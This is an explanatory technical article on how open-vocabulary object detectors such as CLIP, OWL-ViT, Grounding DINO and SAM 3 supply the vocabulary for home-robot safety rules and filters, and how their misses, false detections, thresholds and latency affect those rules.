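# Open-vocabulary object detectors in home-robot safety monitors

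## What a robot's safety vocabulary is, and what it leaves out

A home robot that vacuums floors, fetches things or clears tables can do damage in the rooms where people live, so its makers give it safety rules. Some rules concern only the robot's own body, such as a speed limit on an arm. Others refer to things in the home, such as knives, children or rugs, and the robot can follow these only if its cameras and software can locate them. A robot's *safety vocabulary* is the set of names for objects and situations that its rules can refer to and its cameras and software can detect.

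Much of a robot's safety vocabulary comes from object detectors, programs that find and label regions of an image. A *closed-set detector* can report only the object classes its developers fixed when they trained it. An *open-vocabulary detector* takes words at runtime and returns the image regions that match them. In principle, a resident could type in the name of a new gadget and have a rule about it the same day, but whether the rule protected anyone would depend on much more than the detector.

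### Monitors and filters

A *safety monitor* watches the robot and its surroundings and reports when a safety rule is, or is about to be, broken. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, describe the general form as a program that checks the system's behaviour at intervals while it runs and raises an alert when something is wrong. Unlike an alert, a *safety filter* acts on the robot's motion, changing its commands as little as possible to keep it within the rules. Sources relate the two differently. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, put monitoring and intervention in separate layers, while the survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats a monitor as one half of every filter.

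Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter for a robot arm that shows what "as little as possible" means. A person or a learned program sends the arm a command, $u_{\text{cmd}}$, which is a set of joint speeds. Leaving aside a term that discourages tilting the load, the filter solves

$$u_{\text{cert}} = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{cmd}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety constraints}$$

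and sends the answer to the motors, 45 times a second. A command that already satisfies the constraints goes through unchanged. Otherwise the arm gets the nearest command that does satisfy them.

The constraints come from the *failure set*, the robot positions or states that the safety rules forbid. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, point out that a robot can be unsafe before it enters the failure set. For example, a drone flying too fast towards a wall is already unsafe although it has hit nothing. A filter therefore has to keep the robot in a smaller region, the safe set, from which it can stay out of the failure set indefinitely. There are good mathematical methods for computing that region, some of them with proofs, but the proofs start from a failure set that somebody has supplied and don't cover anything missing from it. One of the paper's household examples is a robot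 vacuum cleaner that should not damage valuables or bump into toddlers, and a range sensor can't identify either.

### How a rule rests on propositions

Take the rule "never hold a knife within one metre of a child". To check it by machine, an engineer breaks it into *atomic propositions*, which Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define as statements that are either true or false and that do not break down into simpler ones. The knife rule needs two: $k$, "a knife is in the gripper", and $c$, "a child is within one metre of the gripper". In the notation that Tumova and colleagues use, the rule is

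$$\mathcal{G}\,\neg(k \wedge c)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ stands for "always", $\neg$ for "not" and $\wedge$ for "and".

The logic is easy, but supplying values for $k$ and $c$ at every moment is hard, and in a kitchen those values must come from perception. Kapoor and colleagues note that even "the gripper is holding the object" requires an extra classifier, detector, or hand-built code, and that engineers may need another module to write rules about dropping as well as holding. Linking a word in a rule to a region of the image and a place in the room is called *grounding*. Grounding is enough of a problem that *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) takes the rules as given and deals only with learning to ground their terms in raw observations.

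Grounding failures are also easy to overlook. If the detector misses a child, $c$ is false, the rule holds, and the monitor raises no alert, just as in an empty room. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* when they checked photographs against food-safety and building codes. Objects that their detector missed became "silent gaps" in the scene description that the rules ran on.

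Several research projects on robot safety rules avoid the problem by working in simulation. *SafeManip* (2026) checks 20 rules built from 52 propositions and reads each object's category from the simulator's records. *LogicGuard* (2025) generates its propositions automatically from the simulator's inventory, one for each object in the robot's hand and one for each pair of objects that might touch or contain each other. These are reasonable ways to study rules and planning, but they do not test whether a robot with a camera could determine the same values.

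### Why a closed list makes a finite rule book

The best-known closed list is that of COCO, a collection of labelled photographs on which developers have trained many detectors. To compile it, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014, *Microsoft COCO*) gathered 272 candidate names from earlier datasets, a list of frequently used words, and children aged four to eight, whom they asked to name every object they could see. The researchers then voted on each candidate by how common it was, how useful for applications and how much variety it added. They chose 91 and released 80 of them with full outlines. Danger was not a criterion, and the rejected candidates included carpet, candle and power outlet. Hair brush was among the 91 but was left out of the release because the photographs held too few of them.

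*CoLLaVO* (2024) lists all 80 COCO classes, which include person, knife, laptop, book and hair drier, but not child or rug. So a robot with a COCO detector cannot apply the knife rule as written. Its makers can either leave the rule out or widen it to cover every person, which would also stop the robot from holding a knife beside an adult who is cooking.

A longer list still leaves out some objects. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025), a method for learning which objects a robot should keep away from, uses a lookup table of 338 categories, including soldering irons and space heaters. Brunke and colleagues matched objects to text with a model that can in principle handle any phrase, but they took the phrases from an existing dataset's category list, so the vocabulary was still limited to those categories.

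Improving a detector does not help it report an object that its vocabulary has no word for. *Decide Before You Move* (2026), a study of robots searching scanned buildings for named objects, replaces the detector in one test with an oracle that reads the building's own labels. In one building, the map contained a clock but the labels had no clock class, so the oracle could not report the clock in any of the 57 search episodes there.

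### What geometry leaves out

A robot might try to avoid collisions without naming objects. Depth cameras and laser scanners show where surfaces are, and a filter can keep the robot from hitting them without identifying them. This works well for walls. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in two simulated homes. The owner wanted the robot to avoid an expensive rug in the hallway of one home and a living room corner with a workout mat and weights in the other. One version of the robot had a safety filter that used only the obstacles on its geometric map, and it drove through both areas. In the living room, the filter never intervened because the forbidden corner looked the same as free floor on the map.

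Even when an object stands out from its surroundings, its shape does not show what could damage it. A closed laptop and a large book look much the same to a depth camera. Brunke and colleagues had a person steer the arm over a table while a filter prevented only collisions. With a dry sponge in the gripper and books on the table, the arm broke no rule. With a cup of water over the same books, it broke a rule in 65% of time steps, and with a lit candle over a laptop and books, in 51%. Each figure averages only five runs, and the 65% figure has a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so they are weak evidence of how often a robot at home would spill anything. They do show that a filter can prevent every collision and still let the robot carry water over things that water ruins.

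The right distance can also depend on the names of objects. Kim, Chen and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks in, and suggest a clearance of 1.0 metre instead of the 0.3 metres that would be enough to avoid a collision. Those numbers are illustrative, but a filter with only shape data has no basis for choosing between them.

### The hair straightener and the four steps

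In an invented example, someone leaves a hot hair straightener on a bathroom shelf and goes to answer the door. A home robot comes in to put away clean towels on the same shelf. Its collision rule keeps its arm from hitting the straightener but doesn't stop the robot from laying a towel on top of it.

For the robot to behave safely because of a rule about hair straighteners, four things have to go right:

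1. Someone thinks of the hazard.
2. Someone chooses a word for it.
3. The detector finds the object.
4. The rule turns the object's location into a limit on motion.

An open-vocabulary detector only detects objects. A designer, a resident or a language model has to anticipate the hazard. Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026) argue in *Identifying the Unknown* that a robot whose detector needs a list of words cannot recognise anything new, because it can find only what someone has told it to look for. Their alternative flags whatever does not belong on a known tabletop, then names it from a list of about 43,000 nouns. It could report a hair straightener to a planner without being told to look for one, but something would still have to work out that hair straighteners burn towels.

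"Hair straightener", "flat iron" and "heat source" could all describe the same object, but a detector may respond to them differently. Kim, Kwack and colleagues traced misses to overly abstract words and technical jargon, and had a second model propose plainer substitutes until the detector responded. An ordinary colour camera does not measure temperature, and the rule vocabulary may have no word for "hot" either. In *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing household robot agents, a language model writes safety rules using ten permitted object states, which include on, off, plugged in and plugged out, but not hot. A straightener that someone unplugged a minute ago would count as off and unplugged but would still scorch a towel, so the cautious course is to treat every straightener as hot.

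The detector returns a box in a flat image, so the robot needs depth measurements to place that box in the room before it can set a limit there. For a robot on wheels, Santos and colleagues project the box onto the floor and add the resulting patch to the failure set. For an arm, the limit has to be a volume. To forbid carrying water above a laptop, Brunke and colleagues take the measured points on the laptop's surface, copy them upwards beyond the arm's reach, and fit a smooth closed shape around the whole column. The filter then keeps the gripper out of that shape. A similar column over the straightener would keep the towel off it.

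Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, trace a longer chain, from the task and the intended requirement to what physically happens, and stress that success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. In one of their examples, a robot lifts a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher, and pulls the pitcher off the table without touching it. Even a perfect detector with lamp, cord and pitcher in its vocabulary would not be enough here, because the safety rule also needs information about how those objects are connected.

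### Measuring the detection step

An open-vocabulary detector takes a word or phrase, called the *prompt*, and scores how well each candidate region matches it. A region counts as a detection if its score is above the *score threshold*. A *miss* occurs when the detector fails to report an object that is present and named in a prompt. A *false detection*, also called a hallucinated detection, is a report of an object that is not there. Allgeuer and colleagues observe that detectors working from a list of prompts frequently produce false detections when shown objects outside the list.

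*Recall* is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are correct. Suppose a robot takes 200 photographs of bathroom shelves, 40 of which show one hair straightener each, and runs the prompt "hair straightener" on all of them at two thresholds. The numbers are made up:

| Score threshold | Reports | Correct | False detections | Misses | Recall | Precision |
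|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 30 | 6 | 10 | 30/40 = 75% | 30/36 = 83% |
| 0.2 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 4 | 36/40 = 90% | 36/60 = 60% |

With a lower threshold, the detector finds six more straighteners but also makes eighteen more false detections, each of which could needlessly stop or reroute the robot. The better setting depends on what the rule has the robot do when the detector reports an object.

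Recall covers only the objects named in a detector's prompts. If nobody enters a prompt for hair straighteners, failing to detect the one on the shelf does not lower the score. A detector can therefore have perfect recall in a home with many hazards that nobody has named.

Published figures also depend on what counts as correct. In the usual test, which Lin and colleagues applied in 2014, the area shared by the reported box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover, must be at least 0.5. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), a study of detectors that miss people, combines that overlap test with a score threshold of 0.5 and labels an image safe only if the detector finds every person in it. Kim, Kwack and colleagues set their score threshold at 0.8. A recall figure published without its threshold is therefore hard to compare with any other. A box that passes the overlap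 test may still be too loosely placed for a rule specified in centimetres.

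## How a detector turns words into detections

The detector computes one list of numbers from the prompt and another from part of an image, and each match score measures how well the two lists agree. The main designs since 2021 differ in when the detector compares the lists and what it does with the result. Both choices affect which safety rules a robot can run and how quickly it can check them.

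### Matching whole pictures with captions

Many open-vocabulary detectors build on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), an OpenAI model described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so a program can compare a picture directly with a phrase.

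The researchers collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained both encoders together, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch of $N$ pairs, the program compared every image with every text. It then adjusted the encoders to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2-N$ wrong ones. This is called contrastive training. The measure of similarity between an image embedding $\mathbf{v}$ and a text embedding $\mathbf{t}$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

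$$s(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|\,\|\mathbf{t}\|}$$

It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user embeds a list of class names and picks the name whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. An ordinary classifier learns weights for each class, so adding a class requires labelled photographs and retraining. CLIP uses text embeddings in place of those weights, so adding a class takes one run of the text encoder. All the detectors below depend on some form of this substitution.

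Matching words to objects works only for things that the image-text training pairs covered. Radford and colleagues searched for pairs using 500,000 terms, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term. A gadget that went on sale after they finished is not in the data. The text encoder can still produce an embedding for the gadget's name, because it reads text in fragments rather than whole words, but nothing in training has connected that embedding with the gadget's appearance. A resident who types in the name will get a score, but it may not be useful.

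CLIP also cannot locate objects, because it makes one embedding for the whole picture. It can score a photograph of a bathroom against "hair straightener" but cannot show which shelf the straightener is on.

### From pictures to regions

*Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues at Google, 2022) describes how they turned a CLIP-style model into a detector called OWL-ViT. The model's image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and computes an embedding for each, taking the rest of the picture into account. CLIP-style models then merge the patch embeddings into one. OWL-ViT skips that step and feeds each patch embedding to two small output layers. One produces an embedding to compare with the prompts, and the other the coordinates of a box. An image 768 pixels on a side, cut into 32-pixel patches, has 24 × 24 = 576 patches,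 so this version can report at most 576 objects. They then trained the whole model on about two million images in which people had drawn boxes around objects.

The score is the inner product of a patch's embedding and a prompt's embedding, which the model shifts and scales by learned amounts, as *Video OWL-ViT* (2023) summarises it. A sigmoid function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

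$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}+b)}}$$

Each prompt gets its own $p$, and the values for different prompts need not add up to 1. Minderer and colleagues chose this because an object in their training data could have several correct labels. This also helps a robot, since a straightener can match both "hair straightener" and "electrical appliance".

OWL-ViT processes the words and the image separately until that last comparison, so the robot can process an image once and compare it with thousands of prompts. Minderer and colleagues also used embeddings of example photographs as prompts instead of words, and recommend this for objects that are hard to describe, such as specialised technical parts. A photograph may therefore work better than a name for an unusual gadget at home.

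Photographs with hand-drawn boxes are scarce, but captioned photographs are plentiful, so OWLv2, the 2023 successor to OWL-ViT, uses captions to make more training data. According to *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (Pätzold, Nogga and Behnke, 2025), a model matches short phrases from each caption to regions of the picture, and the detector trains on the resulting boxes. These boxes are *pseudo-labels*, meaning labels made by a model rather than a person. They take little human work to produce, but they will omit objects that the labelling model regularly overlooks.

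Another group of CLIP-based models returns outlines instead of boxes. *Image Segmentation Using Text and Image Prompts* (Lüddecke and Ecker, 2021) introduced one of these, CLIPSeg, which adds a small decoder with about 1.1 million trainable parameters to an unchanged CLIP. The decoder takes CLIP's activations at three depths, uses the prompt's embedding as a control signal, and gives each pixel a probability of belonging to what the prompt names. An outline suits a safety filter better than a box because a box around a laptop would also include some of the table.

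Later segmenters use CLIP in other ways. *CLIP as RNN* (2023) needs no further training. It outlines a region for each prompt, checks the region against the prompt, drops prompts that score below a threshold and repeats. *CLIP-Guided SAM* (2026) compares the prompt with every patch, picks five points where the match is good and passes them to a separate model that outlines whatever lies under a point. These segmenters still use CLIP's similarity score, although newer detectors have overtaken the early ones that relied on it.

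### Mixing the words into the image

Grounding DINO brings the words in much earlier. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding DINO*, combined text and image at three stages:

1. Image features and text features repeatedly update each other, so the model's internal description of the picture already depends on the prompt.
2. From more than 10,000 image locations, the model keeps the 900 that best match any part of the prompt.
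3. A decoder refines those 900 candidates into boxes, consulting the image and the text again at each of six layers.

The early mixing is meant to help with phrases as well as single names, and Liu and colleagues show the model locating a "man in blue" and a "child in red" in the same picture. But Pätzold and colleagues note that open-vocabulary detectors tend to overemphasise individual nouns and neglect words for relations, so it is safer to prompt for "knife" and "child" separately and let the rule compute the distance than to prompt for "knife near a child".

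Grounding DINO takes all its category names as one string of at most 256 word fragments. Liu and colleagues designed it to keep unrelated names from influencing each other while it processes the text. But the model still combines image features with the whole string, so the score for "knife" can change when someone adds "rug" to the list. An engineer who tests a name by itself may therefore get different scores than the robot will with its full list.

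Early mixing is also slow when the list is long, because the model must process the image again for each new string. *WeDetect* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LVIS, a collection of photographs with 1,203 object categories. With 40 names in each string, Grounding DINO needs 31 passes over each image, which takes several seconds.

WeDetect, which comes from Tencent's WeChat team, goes back to separate encoders. Fu and colleagues trained it on 15 million images with 330 million boxes. One model found the objects, and a vision-language model named each at several levels of detail, such as "animal", "dog" and "a yellow dog". On a subset of LVIS, the middle-sized WeDetect has an average precision of 47.3, against 27.4 for a Grounding DINO of about the same size. (Average precision combines precision at many levels of recall into one number, up to 100.)

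That is weak evidence against early mixing, because the training also differed. LLMDet, which has Grounding DINO's layout but newer training, scores 44.7 in the same comparison. Most of the improvement seems to come from the training, and the separate encoders mainly make the detector faster.

Because WeDetect encodes images and words separately, it can store the embeddings of the objects it finds and compare them with new words later. If a resident adds a rule about hair straighteners on Tuesday, a robot that saved Monday's embeddings could search them for a hair straightener almost immediately. Grounding DINO would have to process Monday's images again.

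### Separating presence from position

In OWL-ViT, each candidate's score has to reflect both whether the named object is present and whether the candidate is in the right place. These tasks conflict to some extent, because recognising a half-hidden object often requires clues from the whole room, while drawing a tight box requires focusing on one spot. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) separates them. The model, from Meta, takes a short noun phrase or an example image and outlines every matching object in photographs or video. It combines the words with the image early, as Grounding DINO does, but handles one phrase at a time.

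Its new part is a *presence token*, which looks at the whole image and estimates the probability that the phrase applies to anything in it. Each candidate region then gets a score on the assumption that it does. The final score is the product:

$$p(\text{region matches}) = p(\text{region matches} \mid \text{phrase applies}) \times p(\text{phrase applies})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot prompts SAM 3 for "candle" in a bathroom that has none. A round soap dish gets a region score of 0.8, but the presence score is 0.1. Their product is 0.08, below the cut-off of 0.5 that Carion and colleagues use, so SAM 3 reports nothing. In another bathroom, a real candle half hidden behind a plant gets a region score of 0.9, but the presence score is only 0.5. The product is 0.45, so the robot misses the candle.

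All regions share the presence score, so one low value suppresses every candidate in the image. Fixing the score at 1 would prevent this but would be risky in a safety monitor. SAM 3 learned its region scores only from images that contained the named thing, so it has not learned to keep them low when the thing is absent. Carion and colleagues suggest fixing the score at 1 for counting objects already known to be there.

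SAM 3's ability to reject absent objects comes at least as much from its training data as from its design. The data include *hard negatives*, phrases for things that are not in the image but are easily confused with something that is. Carion and colleagues scored how well the model decides whether a thing is present, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Adding the presence token raised the score from 0.77 to 0.82 but slightly worsened the outlines. In a separate set of training runs, adding 30 hard negatives per image raised the score from 0.44 to 0.68.

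SAM 3 supports prompts made of a noun with one or two attributes, and a language model has to break up longer descriptions first. Some short phrases, such as "mouse", have two meanings, and SAM 3 has an extra component that selects one. A safety monitor could therefore apply a rule about mice in the kitchen to computer mice without anyone noticing.

Meta released SAM 3.1, which tracks many objects at once faster than SAM 3, on 27 March 2026, according to its *SAM 3* release notes. SAM 3 and WeDetect both score well above the original versions of OWL-ViT and Grounding DINO on LVIS, so the older models' results are a poor guide to what a 2026 detector can find. The consequences of comparing prompts with regions apply to both old and new models.

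### Best label or threshold

One way to turn a detector's scores into detections is to give each object the highest-scoring name on a list. Another is to test each prompt's score separately against a threshold.

Suppose a robot has three prompts, "candle", "hairbrush" and "towel", and finds four objects on a bathroom shelf. The similarity scores are invented:

| Object | "candle" | "hairbrush" | "towel" | Best label | Threshold of 0.26 |
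|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.12 | candle | candle |
| Folded towel | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.29 | towel | towel |
| Hair straightener | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.12 | hairbrush | nothing |
| Soap dish | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.17 | candle | nothing |

A detector that always picks the best-matching label gives every object a name from its list, even when none is right. If it labels a soap dish as a candle, the robot won't put a towel beside it, which is only a nuisance. Mistaking a hair straightener for a hairbrush is more dangerous, because the robot may lay a towel on it while it is hot.

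Converting the scores to percentages can hide the problem. A common method, the softmax function, multiplies each score by a constant, raises $e$ to the result and divides that by the total for all the names. With a constant of 100, the maximum allowed in CLIP's training, the soap dish gets 84% for "candle" and the straightener gets more than 99.9% for "hairbrush". These percentages only compare the three names with each other, so they do not show that any of them is right.

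With a threshold, the robot can report nothing for an object, which here avoids both wrong names. But the straightener is still unprotected, because the robot's output is the same as for an empty shelf. Lowering the threshold to 0.22 makes the robot report "hairbrush" again. A fourth prompt, "hair straightener", would help, because it might score 0.33 on the straightener and give the right answer under either method.

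Real scores are less clear-cut. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested several ways of recognising that an object is not on the list. In the five image classifiers where they could compare the two, raw cosine similarity worked less well than softmax scores. They judged none of the methods reliable enough for safety-critical use. Their detector tests, all on older models, produced many false detections.

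### Scores for different prompts

The example applied one threshold to all three prompts, which assumes that a score of 0.26 for "candle" is as strong a match as 0.26 for "towel". The detector's design doesn't guarantee this. Some names match many things loosely, and others score low even on a perfect example.

The problem persists in newer models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoCo-SAM3* that SAM 3's responses to different prompts have no common scale. In one of their pictures, the outlines for "sofa" and "towel" overlap. Synonyms for one object can also produce inconsistent responses. Their method compares each pixel with all the candidate names, merges the evidence from synonyms, and adds the result to SAM 3's own scores. This makes scores for different names comparable, but each pixel then gets the best-scoring name, so an object missing from the list can again get a wrong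 one.

The right threshold also depends on how often the object appears. Lüddecke and Ecker note that 0.5 is the natural choice for CLIPSeg, but that the best value can be far from 0.5 when a prompt matches more or less often in use than in training. They trained with some prompts that matched nothing in the picture, but in a home, a prompt for a hair straightener would match nothing in almost every image.

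Researchers often set one threshold for everything. Stone, Xiao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Open-World Object Manipulation using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models*, where they used OWL-ViT to locate the object a Google robot should pick up. That is reasonable for fetching, where a wrong box usually leads to a failed grasp. Pätzold and colleagues instead tuned the threshold for each detector and each set of images when they compared detectors.

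A safety rule needs a more carefully set threshold, ideally one for each prompt. Setting one requires photographs of the object in rooms like those where the robot works, as well as photographs without it. The main attraction of an open vocabulary is that a resident can type an object's name without collecting these photographs, but a resident who does so won't know how often the detector will miss the object.

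### An open vocabulary is still a list

Miller and colleagues argue that these models are still limited to a finite set of classes, now defined by the current list of prompts rather than by the training classes. If an object's name is not on that list, the model will give the object the wrong label or no label, even if it learned about that kind of object from internet data.

Each name added to the list is another chance for the detector to be wrong, so listing every noun in the dictionary would create new errors. When Miller and colleagues added more and more related names to image classifiers' list of 1,000, the classifiers got worse both at naming listed objects and at rejecting unlisted ones. Thresholds do not remove this problem. If each of 200 prompts still had a 1% chance of a false detection in an image, the robot would get two false detections per image on average.

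Another option is to add names to the list for unknown objects to match. Miller and colleagues added 2,500 random strings of letters. With one classifier, ImageBind, this more than halved the number of unlisted objects that got a listed name. It also lowered accuracy on listed objects from 76.8% to 68.4%, because some of them matched the random strings too. This is a bad trade-off for a safety monitor if the listed objects it now misses include knives.

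WeDetect offers a more promising approach. Fu and colleagues trained one extra prompt that stands for "any object", without changing the rest of the detector. With 300 boxes allowed per image, the largest version of WeDetect found 84% of the labelled objects in LVIS. A robot could run this prompt alongside its named ones, treat any object that matches no name as unknown, and keep towels and water away from it. The robot could then distinguish the straightener from an empty shelf. However, it would also take the same precautions around many harmless objects, and Fu and colleagues did not test the idea on a robot.

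### Speed on a robot's own computer

Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3, running on an Nvidia H200 data-centre processor, takes 30 milliseconds to process an image with more than 100 detected objects. SAM 3 handles one phrase at a time. It can encode the image once, but the later stages must run again for every phrase, so a longer safety vocabulary adds computation.

Video takes more computation because the work grows with the number of objects SAM 3 is tracking. To keep up with 30 frames per second, Carion and colleagues used two H200s for up to 10 objects and eight for up to 64. According to Meta's *SAM 3.1* model card, the new version is about seven times faster with 128 objects on a single H100, an earlier data-centre processor. Neither chip is suited to a home robot, where the main obstacle is doing the calculations fast enough on a battery. Memory is less of a problem, as SAM 3's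 roughly 850 million parameters would fit in under two gigabytes at two bytes each.

Smaller models run faster. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, WeDetect's three sizes run at 62.5, 35.1 and 6.0 frames per second, from smallest to largest, and Grounding DINO's two sizes run at 6.0 and 2.1. The table does not name the processor, so these figures are useful mainly for ranking the models. Speeds also vary between tests, and Liu and colleagues report 8.37 frames per second for the smaller Grounding DINO, compared with 6.0 here.

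Pätzold and colleagues ran a retrained Grounding DINO detector on a household robot, a two-armed PAL Robotics TIAGo++ that their team entered in the RoboCup@Home 2024 competition. The robot's Nvidia RTX A4500 Mobile, a laptop graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, ran the detector and a tracker alongside other demanding programs. In timing tests on unspecified hardware, the detector took about 0.4 seconds per update, and outlining the objects took another 0.14. Writing the prompts with a vision-language model took 5 to 8 seconds more, but a safety monitor with a fixed list of prompts could skip this step.

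When detections update every 0.54 seconds, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 27 centimetres between updates. In that time, Brunke and colleagues' filter, which adjusts the arm's motion 45 times a second, would send about 24 commands based on a single image. The delay hardly matters for a laptop on a table, but a child walking at one metre per second would move 54 centimetres, more than the 0.3-metre clearance in the hot-pan example.

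A long list of labels further slows detectors that combine the words with the image early. For the roughly 200 labels in Brunke and colleagues' experiments, Grounding DINO would need five passes of 40 names each. At 6.0 passes per second, that is about 0.8 seconds per image. WeDetect can embed the 200 names in advance and needs one pass per image.

Robot builders have mostly coped with the detector's slowness by running it less often. Stone and colleagues ran OWL-ViT only on the first image of each task so that the arm could move in real time, and relied on the control program to detect whether the object moved. Pätzold and colleagues ran their detector when new objects might have come into view and used the faster tracker to follow known objects. Both methods suit a robot fetching an object. In a safety monitor, the tracker can follow a knife that the detector has already found, but the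 system can't report a child who comes through the door until the detector runs again.

Running the detector on every frame does not entirely solve this. In video, SAM 3 by default holds back its output for 15 frames, about half a second, and discards any new object that it detects in fewer than half of them. This removes many false detections, but the robot learns of the child half a second late, even with a data-centre processor.

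## What detection errors do to a safety rule

Even a fast detector will sometimes miss a knife or report one that is not there. The harm depends on how the rule makes the robot respond to a detection and on whether the error repeats in the next camera frame.

### Rules that add a region

A robot that combines a geometric map with a detector has a failure set of this form:

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{F}_{\text{geo}} \cup R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n$$

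Here $\mathcal{F}_{\text{geo}}$ contains the positions where the robot would hit a wall, table or other surface. Each $R_i$ is the region that a rule forbids around one detected hazard, such as the column of space above a laptop.

A detection can only enlarge this set. If the detector misses the laptop, the set lacks the column above it, but the filter still prevents collisions. The robot is then as safe around the laptop as it would be with geometry alone. If the detector reports a laptop that is not there, the robot loses some free space and may have to detour or stop. A low score threshold therefore suits rules of this kind, as long as the robot can still do its work.

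How long an error lasts depends on how the robot updates the set. Santos and colleagues add their floor patches like this:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\,t+1} = \mathcal{F}^{\,t} \cup \text{proj}(\text{new boxes})$$

This formula never removes a region. One correct detection of a rug therefore protects that part of the rug for the rest of the run, even if the detector misses it in every later frame, but one false detection blocks its patch of floor for just as long. A false block matters little in a run of 26 seconds, the length of one of Santos and colleagues' trials on a real robot, but a robot that works all day would need some way to delete regions. Santos and colleagues also recommend statistical calibration of the detector's output, which is one way to set a threshold.

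### Rules that relax

Other rules use perception to permit an action, such as "start the dryer if no pet is in the drum". If the detector misses a cat asleep among the towels, the robot starts the dryer.

| Type of rule | Example | Effect of a miss | Effect of a false detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a limit on a detection | Keep towels away from a hair straightener | The limit is absent | Needless detour or stop |
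| Relaxes on a detection | Drive only where there is floor | Needless detour or stop | Permits harm |
| Relaxes on an absence | Start the dryer if no pet is inside | Permits harm | Needless refusal |

A rule's type depends on what would happen without the detector, not on how the rule is worded. "Start the dryer unless there is a pet inside" means the same as the rule above. If the robot would have started the dryer anyway, the detector can only prevent harm. But if a person would have looked in the drum first, the detector replaces a better check, and every miss adds a new danger. Misses also add danger under the knife rule if the robot's makers would never have let it carry knives without a child detector.

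A dirty lens, a dark drum or a crashed detector also produces "no pet", whether or not a cat is inside. A safer rule would require the robot to recognise an empty drum before starting the dryer. Because this rule permits the action only after a detection, a blank image could not start the dryer, though a false detection of an empty drum could still kill the cat.

Some systems contain both types. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, describe CORE, a safety filter in which a vision-language model names hazards and safe surfaces, and SAM 3 outlines them. CORE divides the floor into squares 20 centimetres wide and estimates the probability that each is safe:

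$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

Each count is the number of measured points that fell in the square, and the robot may enter if the estimate is at least 0.5. When CORE misses a spill, the spill's points can count as floor, which adds evidence that the square is safe. If three looks miss the spill and the next three find it, with the same number of points each time, the estimate is exactly 0.5 and the robot may still drive through. The advantage over a set that only grows is that later looks can outweigh a false detection.

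A detector tuned for one type of rule may be badly tuned for another. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) calculated how likely a simulated car was to obey its rules, given how often its classifier confused a pedestrian, another object and an empty pavement. The car had to stop if there was a pedestrian and keep going if there was not. Raising recall at the expense of precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was none. Maximising either recall or precision could not satisfy all the rules.

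A home robot might use the prompt "adult" in two rules: keep hot drinks away from any adult, and hand over medicine only to an adult. The drinks rule needs a low detection threshold and the medicine rule needs a high one, so the robot should set a separate threshold for each rule, even when rules share a prompt.

### When an added region causes harm

Adding regions is not always safe, because stopping or detouring can itself be dangerous, as a hot-pan example from Kim, Chen and colleagues shows. A fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the robot's plan when a child walks in. The robot freezes halfway between the stove and the counter, still holding the pan, while the child keeps walking. This happens even though the detector has made no error. Kim, Chen and colleagues suggest a keep-out region that moves with the child, so that the robot can slow down, move away and put the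 pan somewhere else. They have not tested this on a robot.

Many filters assume that the robot can always stop safely. CORE's calculation, for example, always has a solution because zero speed is always an available command. This assumption is reasonable for a robot standing on a floor among fixed hazards, but it fails when the hazard is in the robot's gripper or when a person is moving towards the robot.

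Adding a no-go region can also cause an ordinary collision. Santos and colleagues tested a planner that accounted for detected no-go regions but had no safety filter behind it. In the simulated home with the workout area, it could not find another way through and hit an obstacle. The same planner with only the geometric map reached its goal without hitting anything. Adding both the region and a filter solved the problem, so the fault was in how the planner responded to the region. Even so, adding a detector to an existing planner could make a robot more dangerous.

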